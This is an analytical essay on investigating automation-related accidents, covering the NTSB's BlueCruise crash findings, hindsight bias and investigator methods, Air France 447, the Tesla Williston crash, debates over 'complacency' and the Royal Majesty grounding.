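The NTSB gives inconsistent figures for how long the driver looked at the road. It puts the three forward glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in total in its description of the data, but at about 1 second in its analysis. The list of glances supports the longer figure, since 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 1 second, and the looks at the screen account for the other 4 seconds. The 0.4-second figure fits only as the length of his longest single glance.

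The figure of 1 second is approximate because the module recorded his gaze only five times a second. A glance that appears in one reading could have lasted anywhere from an instant to almost 0.4 seconds, and the module could have missed a very short glance between readings. The three forward glances could therefore have lasted from about 0.4 to 1.6 seconds in total. This does not change the main conclusion, because even at the upper end no single glance would have lasted much more than half a second.

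The NTSB's estimate that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds also needs correcting, to 10 to 13 seconds of recorded looking away. The NTSB added the 4 seconds from the module to 5 or 8 seconds for each of the two alerts. But the first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the looking away that triggered it happened before the 30-second period began. The true total may be higher than 10 to 13 seconds, since no record covers every second between the alerts.

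The telematics cannot fill those gaps. The event-based programme is supposed to send data when a value changes, but its last entry came 6 seconds before impact, and the module shows his gaze changing repeatedly after that, so a lack of entries does not prove that his gaze was steady. Without the automation module's data, nobody knows whether the camera or radar detected the Honda, or whether a collision warning sounded. The airbag module shows only that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the car did not request it.

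The monitoring camera also took one photograph, 2 seconds before impact. In it, the driver sits upright with his head on or near the headrest and turned slightly to the right. His left eye looks closed and his right eye partly open. He was more likely blinking or looking down than falling asleep. The photograph alone is consistent with either, and Ford's monitoring system is not designed to detect drowsiness, but the gaze data place his eyes on the console screen at that moment and show them moving to the road and back in the next second. The NTSB also found no evidence of fatigue.

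The NTSB never interviewed the driver, who declined through his lawyer. It relied on video, what he had told the police at the scene, and Ford's notes of a conversation with him about two weeks later. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." According to Ford's notes, he said that he had definitely been paying attention to the road and did not remember any alerts, although the telematics recorded two in the last half minute before the crash. He may have forgotten them or not noticed them.

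His account of the console screen also becomes firmer as the NTSB's report goes on. The factual section says he acknowledged that he "might have glanced" at the screen, but the analysis says he "reported frequently glancing" at it. The conclusion still holds, because the module's gaze data show that he looked at the screen often, but it rests on those data rather than on his own account. The data do not show what was on the screen. The NTSB infers that it was the route to the charging station, and therefore calls navigation the likely distraction.

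### Philadelphia: eyes on the windscreen

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman driving the same model of Ford as in the first crash hit the Elantra while its driver was getting out and the Prius driver was standing beside it. Both men died.

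| Time before impact | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes 52 seconds | First entry, with the car stationary | Event-based telematics |
| About 9 minutes | An outgoing call lasts 5 seconds | Phone records |
| 1 minute 43 seconds | BlueCruise is on in hands-required mode, at 77.7 mph | Event-based telematics |
| 1 minute 26 seconds | BlueCruise changes to hands-free mode, at 78.1 mph | Event-based telematics |
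| 26 seconds | A message and a chime tell the driver to look at the road | Event-based telematics |
| 23 seconds | Her eyes are back on the road | Event-based telematics |
| About 5 seconds | The Elantra is 524 feet ahead and visible, unless another vehicle is in the way | Road layout and recorded speed |
| Last 5 seconds | Her gaze stays on the windscreen | Driver-monitoring module |
| 2.0 and 1.8 seconds | The car detects a moving vehicle about 15 feet to the right | Automation module |
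| 0.4 seconds | The car detects a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead | Automation module |
| Last 0.2 seconds | The software requests a collision warning | Automation module |
| Impact | The Ford is travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), without braking or evasive steering | Airbag module |

The driver told police that the car had been in "auto drive" and she had been doing no more than 64 mph. A witness she had passed earlier estimated 80 mph, which is much closer to the telematics data. The Elantra's own recorder shows the car stationary with its engine idling. The car's front airbag deployed 160 milliseconds after the first impact. Front airbags do not normally deploy when a car is hit from behind, so the NTSB concluded that by then the Elantra had been pushed into the Prius.

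The gaze data explained why the San Antonio driver failed to respond, but they seem to make the Philadelphia driver's failure harder to explain, because the system recorded 5 seconds of uninterrupted attention with high confidence. The photograph from 2 seconds before impact shows a possible reason. At the top edge of the picture, the driver's left hand holds a dark object with a straight bottom edge and curved corners, with her thumb wrapped around it. She is upright, with both eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the wheel.

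The phone records show she was not on a call or texting, but they do not cover most apps. The police could not download the phone's data, and the NTSB could not obtain the phone. The NTSB could, however, test whether the monitoring system would have detected someone looking at a phone in that position.

### Testing the phone hypothesis

In November 2024, at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, investigators put an "exemplar driver", a stand-in for the crash driver, in a stationary 2022 Mach-E. Ford simulated the conditions that switch on the monitoring system and connected a screen showing the camera's picture and its classification of the driver's gaze. Investigators adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph. They then positioned the stand-in's face, shoulders, forearms and hands to match the photograph, with only the bottom of the phone in view.

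The driver looked at each target in turn and said "done", and the investigators noted where the system recorded his gaze. He did this without a phone, with a 6-by-3-inch phone held horizontally, and with the phone held vertically. The phone was one target, and the others were markers just inside and just outside the area that the system treats as windscreen. The system's estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the markers' distance from the driver, so the investigators placed the markers at least 2.6 inches from the area's boundary.

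| What he looked at | No phone | Phone horizontal | Phone vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel (a marker, or the phone) | Instruments | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Lower windscreen, left and right | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Instruments and windscreen, alternating | Instruments |

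The system misjudged a look at the top of the steering wheel only when the test driver was holding a phone there. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see objects between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The system estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but does not detect what blocks it. Holding the phone above the rim presumably raised his line of sight just enough for the system to conclude that he was looking at the windscreen.

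The no-phone condition shows that the system was working and could distinguish nearby targets. But only one man looked at the targets, in a parked car, and he was three inches taller than the woman whose position he was copying, so he may have sat slightly differently. The test shows that a driver could look at a phone in that position without the system detecting it, but not that this driver did, or that the object in the photograph was a phone. The NTSB keeps to this distinction when it says that the system "would have permitted" her to use a phone without an alert, and that she was "likely" doing so. It goes further when it suggests that she held the phone there to avoid alerts. She had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash, but people also hold phones at eye level because it is comfortable.

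### Alcohol, speed and the car in front

Even if the driver was looking at the road, she may have failed to respond because she had been drinking. A hospital sample taken about three and a half hours after the crash contained 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of blood. Serum holds more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2 to get a whole-blood level of 0.105. It then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 an hour, and estimated that her level when she crashed was 0.14 to 0.19, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment.

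This estimate assumes that she had absorbed all the alcohol before the crash. That is less certain because her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, which can delay alcohol absorption. If she was still absorbing alcohol at the time of the crash, the true figure would have been lower. A second blood test found 0.078, but nobody documented when the sample was taken, so it is little help. The THC level could have come from recent use by an occasional user or much earlier use by a frequent one.

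The phone, the alcohol or both could explain why she did not react, and the gaze data fit all three possibilities. The NTSB lists impairment, disengagement and speeding as "potentially interacting factors" in the Philadelphia crash, without ranking them. The San Antonio data are easier to interpret on this point, because police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated and he was demonstrably looking elsewhere.

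Speed shortened the time available. At the work zone's 45 mph limit, the Elantra would have been in view for 7.9 seconds instead of 5. Safety organisations had also tested the approaching car's collision warning and emergency braking in that lower speed range, and the NTSB concludes that these systems would have been more likely to help there.

Even the 5 seconds are uncertain because of another vehicle. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB concluded that it was probably the moving vehicle the Ford detected 2 seconds before impact. By then the Genesis was in the centre lane, just beyond the Elantra. The automation module stored only 2 seconds of data, so nobody knows when the Genesis changed lanes or how long it had blocked the view.

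This weakens the NTSB's finding that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to see the hazard and begin to avoid it. In its supporting analysis, the NTSB refers to an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit. A sober driver watching the road at 71 mph could have stopped with the full 5 seconds of view. If the Genesis hid the Elantra until about 2 seconds before impact, the same driver would have had about 210 feet and, given the response times from the simulator study, almost no time to brake. The swerve would have been a warning, but the records do not show how much of it was visible from the Ford.

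Investigators also had to infer whether the driver was using Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which follows speed limits and allows a cruise speed of up to 20 mph above them. Because 71 mph is more than 20 mph above the 45 mph limit, the NTSB concluded that the feature was off. That conclusion depends on the camera having read the temporary 45 mph signs, because the car's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The NTSB thinks the camera should have read the signs, since they were clearly visible and the camera takes precedence over the map, but no record confirms that it did.

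### Ford's explanation and the probable causes

Ford's response to the NTSB was mainly about the limits of its sensors. Ford said it would not expect current emergency braking systems using radar and a camera to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these, citing the high speed, the darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. In Philadelphia the Ford's detection confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5.

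Adaptive cruise control didn't help either. Both Fords were travelling above 65 mph, and Ford designed the system not to slow down at those speeds for any vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford said it wanted to avoid false alarms, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. It described its approach as consistent with the rest of the industry.

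The NTSB gave its probable causes at a board meeting on 31 March 2026. For the San Antonio crash, the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond to the Honda because he was distracted, probably by the navigation system. The NTSB attributed the distraction to disengagement from driving and overreliance on BlueCruise. That is a conclusion about his state of mind, so it needs more evidence than the direction of his gaze. The contributing factors were the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver's impairment. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas limit, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

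In the Philadelphia crash, the probable cause was that the driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. The NTSB again attributed the distraction to overreliance on the system, and this time also to misuse of it. The contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature adequately with BlueCruise. Neither crash's probable cause statement mentions the driver monitoring system. Its reset rule and its inability to detect a phone at the top of the wheel appear only in the NTSB's findings.

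## Inferring what the operator understood

When the NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise, it inferred his beliefs from his behavior. The gaze data do not show whether he trusted the car to stop for an obstacle or had stopped thinking about obstacles. The two explanations point to different weaknesses in the design.

Investigators who study operators' beliefs usually start from local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given what they saw, knew and were trying to do. Banks, Plant and Stanton describe it in *Driver error or designer error* in terms of the operator's goals, current knowledge and focus of attention. It is a useful working assumption because an investigator who cannot see why an action seemed sensible has often missed something that the operator saw. The principle does not imply that the action was right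 or that nobody was careless. It can also fail, for example when a startled person acts before forming any view of the situation.

### The effect of knowing the outcome

Hindsight bias makes local rationality hard to apply. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn how the war ended. The other four groups each read that a different outcome had happened.

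| Outcome | Average estimate, people not told the outcome | Average estimate, people told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff found that telling people an outcome raised their estimates of its likelihood by 15 to 23 percentage points, even though at most one of the four endings could be true. In a further experiment, he asked people who had read the ending to answer as they would have without it, and their estimates were still too high. An investigator therefore cannot remove this bias just by deciding to be fair.

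Woods and colleagues add that the quality of a decision is only loosely connected to its result, so a sound decision can still end badly. An investigator who knows that an alarm was genuine will tend to see the operator's disbelief as foolish. To judge that disbelief properly, the investigator needs to know how often the operator had heard the alarm before, how often it had been false, and what the other instruments showed at the time.

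### Interviewing a surviving operator

The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989, is a way of interviewing people about a difficult incident they have been through. The interviewer goes over the same events several times, in more detail each time:

1. Choose an incident in which the operator's own judgement affected what happened.
2. Ask for the whole story and do not interrupt.
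3. Tell the story back, let the operator correct it, and agree on a timeline.
4. Mark the points at which the operator's understanding changed or another action was possible.
5. Return to each point and ask what the operator saw and heard, what it seemed to mean, what they wanted to achieve, what else they considered, and whether it resembled anything they had met before.
6. Ask how things would have gone if a cue had been missing, or if a less experienced person had been there.

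Suppose the driver in the exit ramp example had run off the road at the bend and survived. Asking "Why didn't you brake?" invites an excuse. With this method, the interviewer would ask what the driver noticed first, the sound of the engine or the bend, and what they thought the car was doing at that moment. A driver who says "I thought it was still following the lorry" has described a belief about the automation, which the investigator can compare with what the display showed.

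The interview still relies on the operator's memory. The operator, too, knows how the event ended, so hindsight affects their account, and they may be facing prosecution. Their answers in the last step are speculation. The method works best when the investigator has already built a timeline from the records and can see where the operator's account differs from it.

### Reconstructing the view of an operator who died

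In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, gave a procedure for working from records. The investigator lays out the events in the ordinary language of the job and divides them into episodes. For each episode, the investigator works out how the operator's surroundings looked and changed, and what the operator was trying to do, was paying attention to and probably knew. The investigator describes the episode in psychological terms, such as "mode error", only after these steps. Someone who starts with the psychological term tends to pick out the facts that fit it.

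The investigator asks what understanding of the situation would make each action reasonable, then checks whether that understanding also fits the next action. Without this check, a clever investigator can invent a sensible motive for almost anything. The operator may also have missed a cue that appears in the record, such as a light that was on while they were looking elsewhere.

### Air France 447: the cues and the actions

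Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people. Shortly after 4 a.m. Paris time on 1 June, it crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. Search teams recovered the two flight recorders almost two years later. The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. After reading the recorders' data, the agency set up a human factors group of pilots, a specialist in cognitive science, a doctor and its own investigators.

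The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat was flying, while the one in the left seat, who had more than twice as many flying hours, was monitoring. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The autopilot switched itself off, and the flight control computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law".

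That change removed the protection against stalling that normal law provides, in which the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. A stall happens when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too steep and the wing loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In alternate law the A330 could stall, and the crew had only a warning, a synthetic voice saying "stall, stall" followed by a cricket sound. Nothing in the cockpit directly displayed the angle of attack.

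The table lists the main cues and actions, with times measured from when the autopilot disconnected. The last column gives interpretations of the situation that would make the actions reasonable. The BEA raises most of these as possibilities, and none is an established fact.

| Seconds | What the pilots could see, hear or feel | What they did | A reading that would make it reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
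| 0 to 4 | Autopilot alarm; the aircraft rolls 8 degrees to the right; the altimeter falsely shows a loss of about 300 feet | The flying pilot takes over and moves the stick left and back | The aircraft is tipping and has dropped below its cruising height |
| 5 to 8 | A brief stall warning | The monitoring pilot asks, "What is that?"; the flying pilot barely reacts | The aircraft is still in normal law, so the warning must be false |
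| 11 to 20 | Wrong or missing airspeeds; a changing list of fault messages, none of which identifies the airspeed fault | The monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds", and reads the messages aloud | Several systems have failed at once |
| 21 to 41 | Altitude rising past 37,000 feet | The monitoring pilot asks the other to descend; he lowers the nose, but not enough | The climb is coming under control |
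| 42 to 46 | An arrow on the speed display may show the aircraft accelerating | The flying pilot reduces thrust | The aircraft is going too fast |
| 46 to 100 | Continuous stall warning; shaking | The flying pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose | Thrust and a nose-up attitude are the way out, as they are just after take-off |
| About 97 | The captain returns and finds the aircraft near its old altitude but falling fast | The copilots tell him they have lost control | Something has failed that neither of them can identify |

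The false altitude reading shows why an investigator has to reconstruct the displays as well as the flight path. On this aircraft, the computers use airspeed to correct the altitude reading, so a blocked Pitot probe also makes the altimeter read low. A pilot who sees a 300-foot drop and raises the nose is responding sensibly to a false reading. The BEA thinks the pilot may have done this, but that shock and his lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude also contributed to the size of the movement.

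Startle accounts for a few seconds of pulling back, but the flying pilot kept pulling. Investigators checked whether an awkward seating position could have made him pull unintentionally, but the seat recovered from the wreckage was adjusted normally for his build. The BEA then offers several explanations without choosing one. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings. He may have been carrying out, half consciously, the climb above the clouds that he had wanted for the previous half hour. The clear sky just above may have attracted him, or turbulence may have masked the effect of his movements. He may also have been too overloaded to attend to the aircraft's pitch at all, in which case there may be no coherent belief to infer.

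The monitoring pilot understood events differently. On an Airbus, one pilot cannot easily see how far the other is moving the sidestick, and at night in cloud there was no horizon outside. He noticed the climb from the instruments and told his colleague to go down. When the nose dropped a little, he seems to have thought the problem was solved and gone back to looking for the fault. He then switched the flying pilot's display to another source of air data, apparently to give him good information. The original source was just about to recover, so the switch kept a false speed on the display for longer. An investigator who looked only at the result would count this reasonable action as another blunder.

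### The stall warning

The second stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. They may not have noticed it. Another alarm, which signals a departure from the selected altitude, had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and the BEA cites laboratory studies in which people under heavy visual workload fail to notice sounds. Alternatively, they may have heard the warning but disbelieved it, or the flying pilot may have believed it but responded with the wrong procedure.

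Evidence from other flights gives some support to the idea that the pilots disbelieved the stall warning. The BEA compared reports from 17 other events in which crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions. Many of those crews had found the stall warning surprising and thought it inconsistent with the situation, and few had turned to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The comparison does not explain why one of the two pilots on this flight kept raising the nose, and some of the other crews had deliberately controlled the aircraft's pitch and thrust before doing anything else.

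Several cues could also have led the flying pilot to think the aircraft was going too fast. The shaking that comes before a stall resembles what pilots expect at excessive speed, the airflow was loud, and a message on the fault display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. His words and actions fit a fear of overspeed. He reduced thrust just before the warning began. Fifty-one seconds into it, he said, "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and soon tried to extend the speedbrakes.

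When the stall warning began, he applied full thrust, which does not fit a belief that the aircraft was flying too fast. He also raised the nose to about the 12.5 degrees that pilots memorise for a stall warning just after take-off. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, had reappeared and was indicating a slight climb. It may have been one of the few indications on the panel consistent with what he was doing. The BEA concludes that he was responding in turn to two opposite dangers, excessive speed and a stall, which fits his actions better than either belief alone.

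That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The BEA first says only that "it is possible" that the pilot flying (PF) thought the aircraft was overspeeding. Later, when discussing training, it says that "overspeed was a strong risk in the PF's mind", without presenting new evidence in between. The Flight Safety Foundation went further and wrote that the crew either thought the warnings were false or mistook the shaking for overspeed. That leaves out the possibility that the crew never registered the warnings.

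### A warning that returned when the nose came down

The stall warning stopped soon after the captain came in, although the aircraft was deeply stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so when all three measured airspeeds drop below 60 knots, the A330's computers treat the angle as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers meant this to prevent false alarms.

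The aircraft was now flying so slowly and at such a steep angle to the air that its measured speeds fell below that limit, and the warning stopped. About half a minute later, the flying pilot, who had been holding the nose up, began to correct the stall by pushing the stick forward. The angle of attack decreased, the airspeeds became valid again, and the warning came back. Anyone relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

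The timing suggests that the reversal does not explain the whole accident. The warning worked properly for the 54 seconds in which the crew had the best chance of recovering, and the reversal began only afterwards. By then the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and the BEA doubted that a crew could have recovered unless it was very determined and clearly understood the situation. The reversal better explains the captain's confusion. He arrived without having seen the climb, heard an alarm that kept stopping and starting, and had two colleagues telling him that they had tried everything.

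### What nobody can learn from the voice recording

A cockpit voice recorder can show that a warning sounded, but not whether a pilot noticed it. The pilots' words are also ambiguous. "We've lost the speeds" could mean the current airspeed, or the marks on the display that show the highest and lowest safe speeds. "What is that?" probably refers to the first stall warning, but the pilot never said so. Neither pilot said what height or pitch he was aiming for.

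The flight data recorder also leaves gaps. It stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display and on the standby instrument, but not the airspeed shown to the pilot who was flying. Investigators could only partly reconstruct that speed for the roughly 40 seconds after the probes froze, and they could not tell which of two icing patterns had occurred. They also had no copy of the weather radar image, did not know whether anyone had cleared messages from the fault display, and had no record of where the pilots were looking.

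Some of these gaps matter for the design. If the pilots never noticed the warning, a more noticeable one might have helped, perhaps one they could feel. If they heard it and thought it false, a louder alarm would have done little. They would have needed a reason to believe it, such as a display of the angle of attack. The records from this flight do not show whether they missed the warning or disbelieved it.

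### Williston and the perceptual cycle

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither he nor the car had braked. As Banks and colleagues recount, NHTSA found no design defect and attributed the crash to human error, suggesting that the driver had been distracted for an extended period. The NTSB later criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and for how the car checked whether they were paying attention. Banks and colleagues thought neither account explained why the driver felt able to hand over so much of the driving.

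To answer that, they used the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976. In this model, a person's expectations, which Neisser called schemata, guide what they do and where they look. Their actions determine what information they get, that information confirms or changes their expectations, and the cycle repeats. An error can start anywhere in the cycle. A cue may be misleading, the person may not look, or the expectation may be wrong.

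Banks and colleagues drew the cycle twice, once for what should have happened and once for what they think did happen. In the first version, an icon turns blue to show that Autopilot is on, and the driver expects to keep watching. He notices the lorry at the junction and checks whether the car has detected it. He sees that the display and the car's behaviour do not match the road ahead, and takes over.

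The second version uses data from the car. Autopilot was on for about 37 minutes, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the time. It gave him seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a sound, and he then put his hands on the wheel for 1 to 3 seconds at a time. For the last 95 seconds, or nearly two miles at the 74 mph he had set, the car detected no vehicle ahead.

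The cycle helps explain how his expectation could have survived the warnings. He had owned the car for about nine months and had posted videos of himself testing Autopilot. Each time it steered correctly without him, he had another reason to expect it to do so again. The warnings could even have strengthened that expectation, since a brief touch of the wheel stopped them and the car drove on as before. Banks and colleagues don't make this last claim, but it follows from their model, and researchers could test it by asking other owners what they thought the warnings were for.

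This adds a possible reason for the inattention and gives investigators cause to examine the driver's earlier experience as well as his last few minutes. It does not establish what he believed, because he may have known Autopilot's limits and become absorbed in something else. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams are subjective and that nobody can validate them for this crash. They cite earlier work that found the model valid and repeatable, but that work drew on pilots' own accounts of their decisions, and no such account can be obtained from this driver.

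The analysis is also unclear about which part of the cycle failed. In one passage, experience had skewed the driver's idea of what Autopilot could do. In another, he failed to activate the right schema, which suggests that he had the right knowledge but did not use it. A designer would need to know which happened, because better information about Autopilot's limits might correct a wrong idea, while a driver who already knew those limits would need a prompt at the right moment.

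### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Investigators often say that an operator who stopped monitoring had become complacent, meaning satisfied with the automation and assuming, without good reason, that all was well. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that the word only renames the behaviour. The investigator infers complacency from the operator's failure to look, then uses complacency to explain that failure. No evidence could count against this explanation, because the only sign of complacency is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

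Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more technical objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, and it is sensible to look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Suppose a warning light stays on for 5 seconds and a busy operator checks it every 20 seconds. The operator will miss about three warnings in four, however conscientious they are. A missed signal is therefore not enough to establish complacency. An investigator would have to show that the operator checked less often than a well-judged division of attention required.

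The best reply is to vary the automation and see whether monitoring changes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the automation's reliability stayed constant, and it handled either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

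People whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82 per cent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. The experimenters assigned the automation, so they did not have to infer the cause from the misses, as an accident investigator would. That answers the charge of circularity, at least for the claim that consistent automation makes people worse at catching its failures.

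It is less clear that the result shows complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. They were evidently able and willing to monitor, and did badly only when they had other work, which is close to Moray and Inagaki's point about dividing attention. The constant group also included people whose automation missed nearly half the malfunctions, and it is odd to call them satisfied with it. Steady performance, good or bad, may have given the group less reason to check.

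Parasuraman and colleagues also measured how many failures people caught, not how often they looked, so someone who looked but missed a failure would count the same as someone who never looked. To call an operator complacent, an investigator needs a record of looking, a standard for how much looking the job required, and some evidence of what the operator expected. The San Antonio records include only a partial record of looking, covering half a minute. The Williston data include none, because they show where the driver's hands were, and he could have been watching the road with his hands off the wheel.

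## Identifying the design weakness behind a breakdown

An investigator needs as much evidence to call a design weak as to call an operator complacent. After forming a good idea of what the operator believed, the investigator still has to find out whether the equipment encouraged that belief or the operator missed something that most people would have caught. Four questions help tell these apart, though each can also mislead.

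| Question | What the answer supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the equipment show its state where the operator would look? | If not, care alone would not have revealed the problem. If so, a lapse is more likely. | A sign can be in plain view and still be easy to miss, and after an accident everyone knows which sign mattered. |
| Would a comparable operator have done the same? | If so, suspect the design or the training. If not, suspect the individual. | Colleagues know how the event ended, and may share the operator's bad habits. |
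| Had others reported the same trouble? | If so, the problem is not peculiar to this operator. | People cannot report errors they never noticed, and widely used equipment attracts more reports. |
| Does the error recur in a simulator? | If so, the task and equipment can produce it in other people. | Participants expect trouble, and small groups miss rare errors. |

Investigators can use what Neil Johnston, an airline pilot who studied human error, called the substitution test. They imagine someone with similar training in the operator's place and ask the operator's peers whether they would have acted differently. But the peers know the outcome and cannot set it aside, just as Fischhoff's subjects could not set aside an ending they had read. Better evidence comes from people who faced the same situation on an earlier shift or another flight, before anyone knew it would matter.

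Earlier reports of difficulty with a device can help identify the design weakness behind an accident. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes hospital pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers, which nurses had long found hard to program. In 2000, a healthy woman who had just given birth died of a morphine overdose from one of these pumps, and the litigation targeted the nurse and the hospital. The earlier complaints make it hard to treat that nurse as unusually careless. They give little indication of how often the error kills, and later estimates of deaths from misprogrammed pumps ranged from 65 to 650.

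Researchers can use a simulator to count how many pilots make an error, but a low count needs careful interpretation. If none of 20 pilots makes an error, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

### Royal Majesty: a silent change of source

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

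According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a cable came loose at the GPS receiver's antenna about 52 minutes into the voyage. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, the compass heading and the speed, but does not account for sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept steering by the receiver's estimates, while the wind and sea carried the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot.

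The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. It then displayed SOL, meaning it had no valid satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning, on a screen about 3 inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and nothing on the console changed. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

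The remote location probably explains why nobody heard the chirps, but not why nobody saw the letters later, because the officers went to the receiver every hour to copy down the ship's position. Between them, they must have stood in front of SOL and DR about thirty times. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them. They were presumably looking for coordinates, and the coordinates looked normal.

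The crew also had a reason not to look for the letters. In earlier GPS failures, which they called "chopping", an alarm usually sounded on the autopilot and the map on the radar screen jumped about. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position from the compass and speed log, and the alarm sounded if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. That check was useful while the receiver had satellite data. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed however far the ship had drifted.

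The mismatch arose between two manufacturers. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to label its data as GPS in either mode, but to mark dead-reckoning positions as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed GPS receiver to send blanks, stop sending, or repeat the same position, and did not program the autopilot to read the "invalid" mark. The industry's data standard allowed a receiver to state which navigation system it was using, but did not include dead reckoning as an option.

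The voyage was a kind of substitution test, because three watch officers and the master used the same equipment over the 34 hours and none of them noticed the fault. That is better evidence than asking colleagues afterwards what they would have done, but it does not amount to four independent trials, because the four had similar gaps in experience and training. None had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before, and they had learned the system largely from other officers on board, without a classroom or simulator course.

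The second officer's conduct on the last watch is harder to blame on the equipment. He did not see a buoy he expected, but told the master he had seen it. He took no action when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. He testified that he had checked the GPS and was on track, which may explain why the missing buoy did not worry him, but does not excuse misleading the master, whose standing orders required officers to report a missed buoy.

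On the previous watch, the chief officer had seen a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance he expected for another buoy. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the one he expected, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. Many officers might have accepted such a good match. His account of checking the GPS is less convincing. He said that at 5 and 6 p.m. he had compared it with Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, and found the two about a mile apart. If the drift was fairly steady, they should have differed by about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

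Officers had earlier complained about a different fault, chopping, and in February 1995 the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce it. The complaints became much less frequent, but the receiver could still fail without setting off an alarm. Tests at Raytheon after the grounding confirmed that a separated cable made the receiver send dead-reckoning positions. Those tests covered only the equipment, and nobody tried the same failure on other crews in a simulator.

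A depth alarm at its usual setting of 3 metres could have given the second officer perhaps 40 minutes' warning, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbours. Somebody forgot to change it. The design also made the mistake hard to notice, because an alarm set to zero is silent, just as a correctly set alarm is in deep water.

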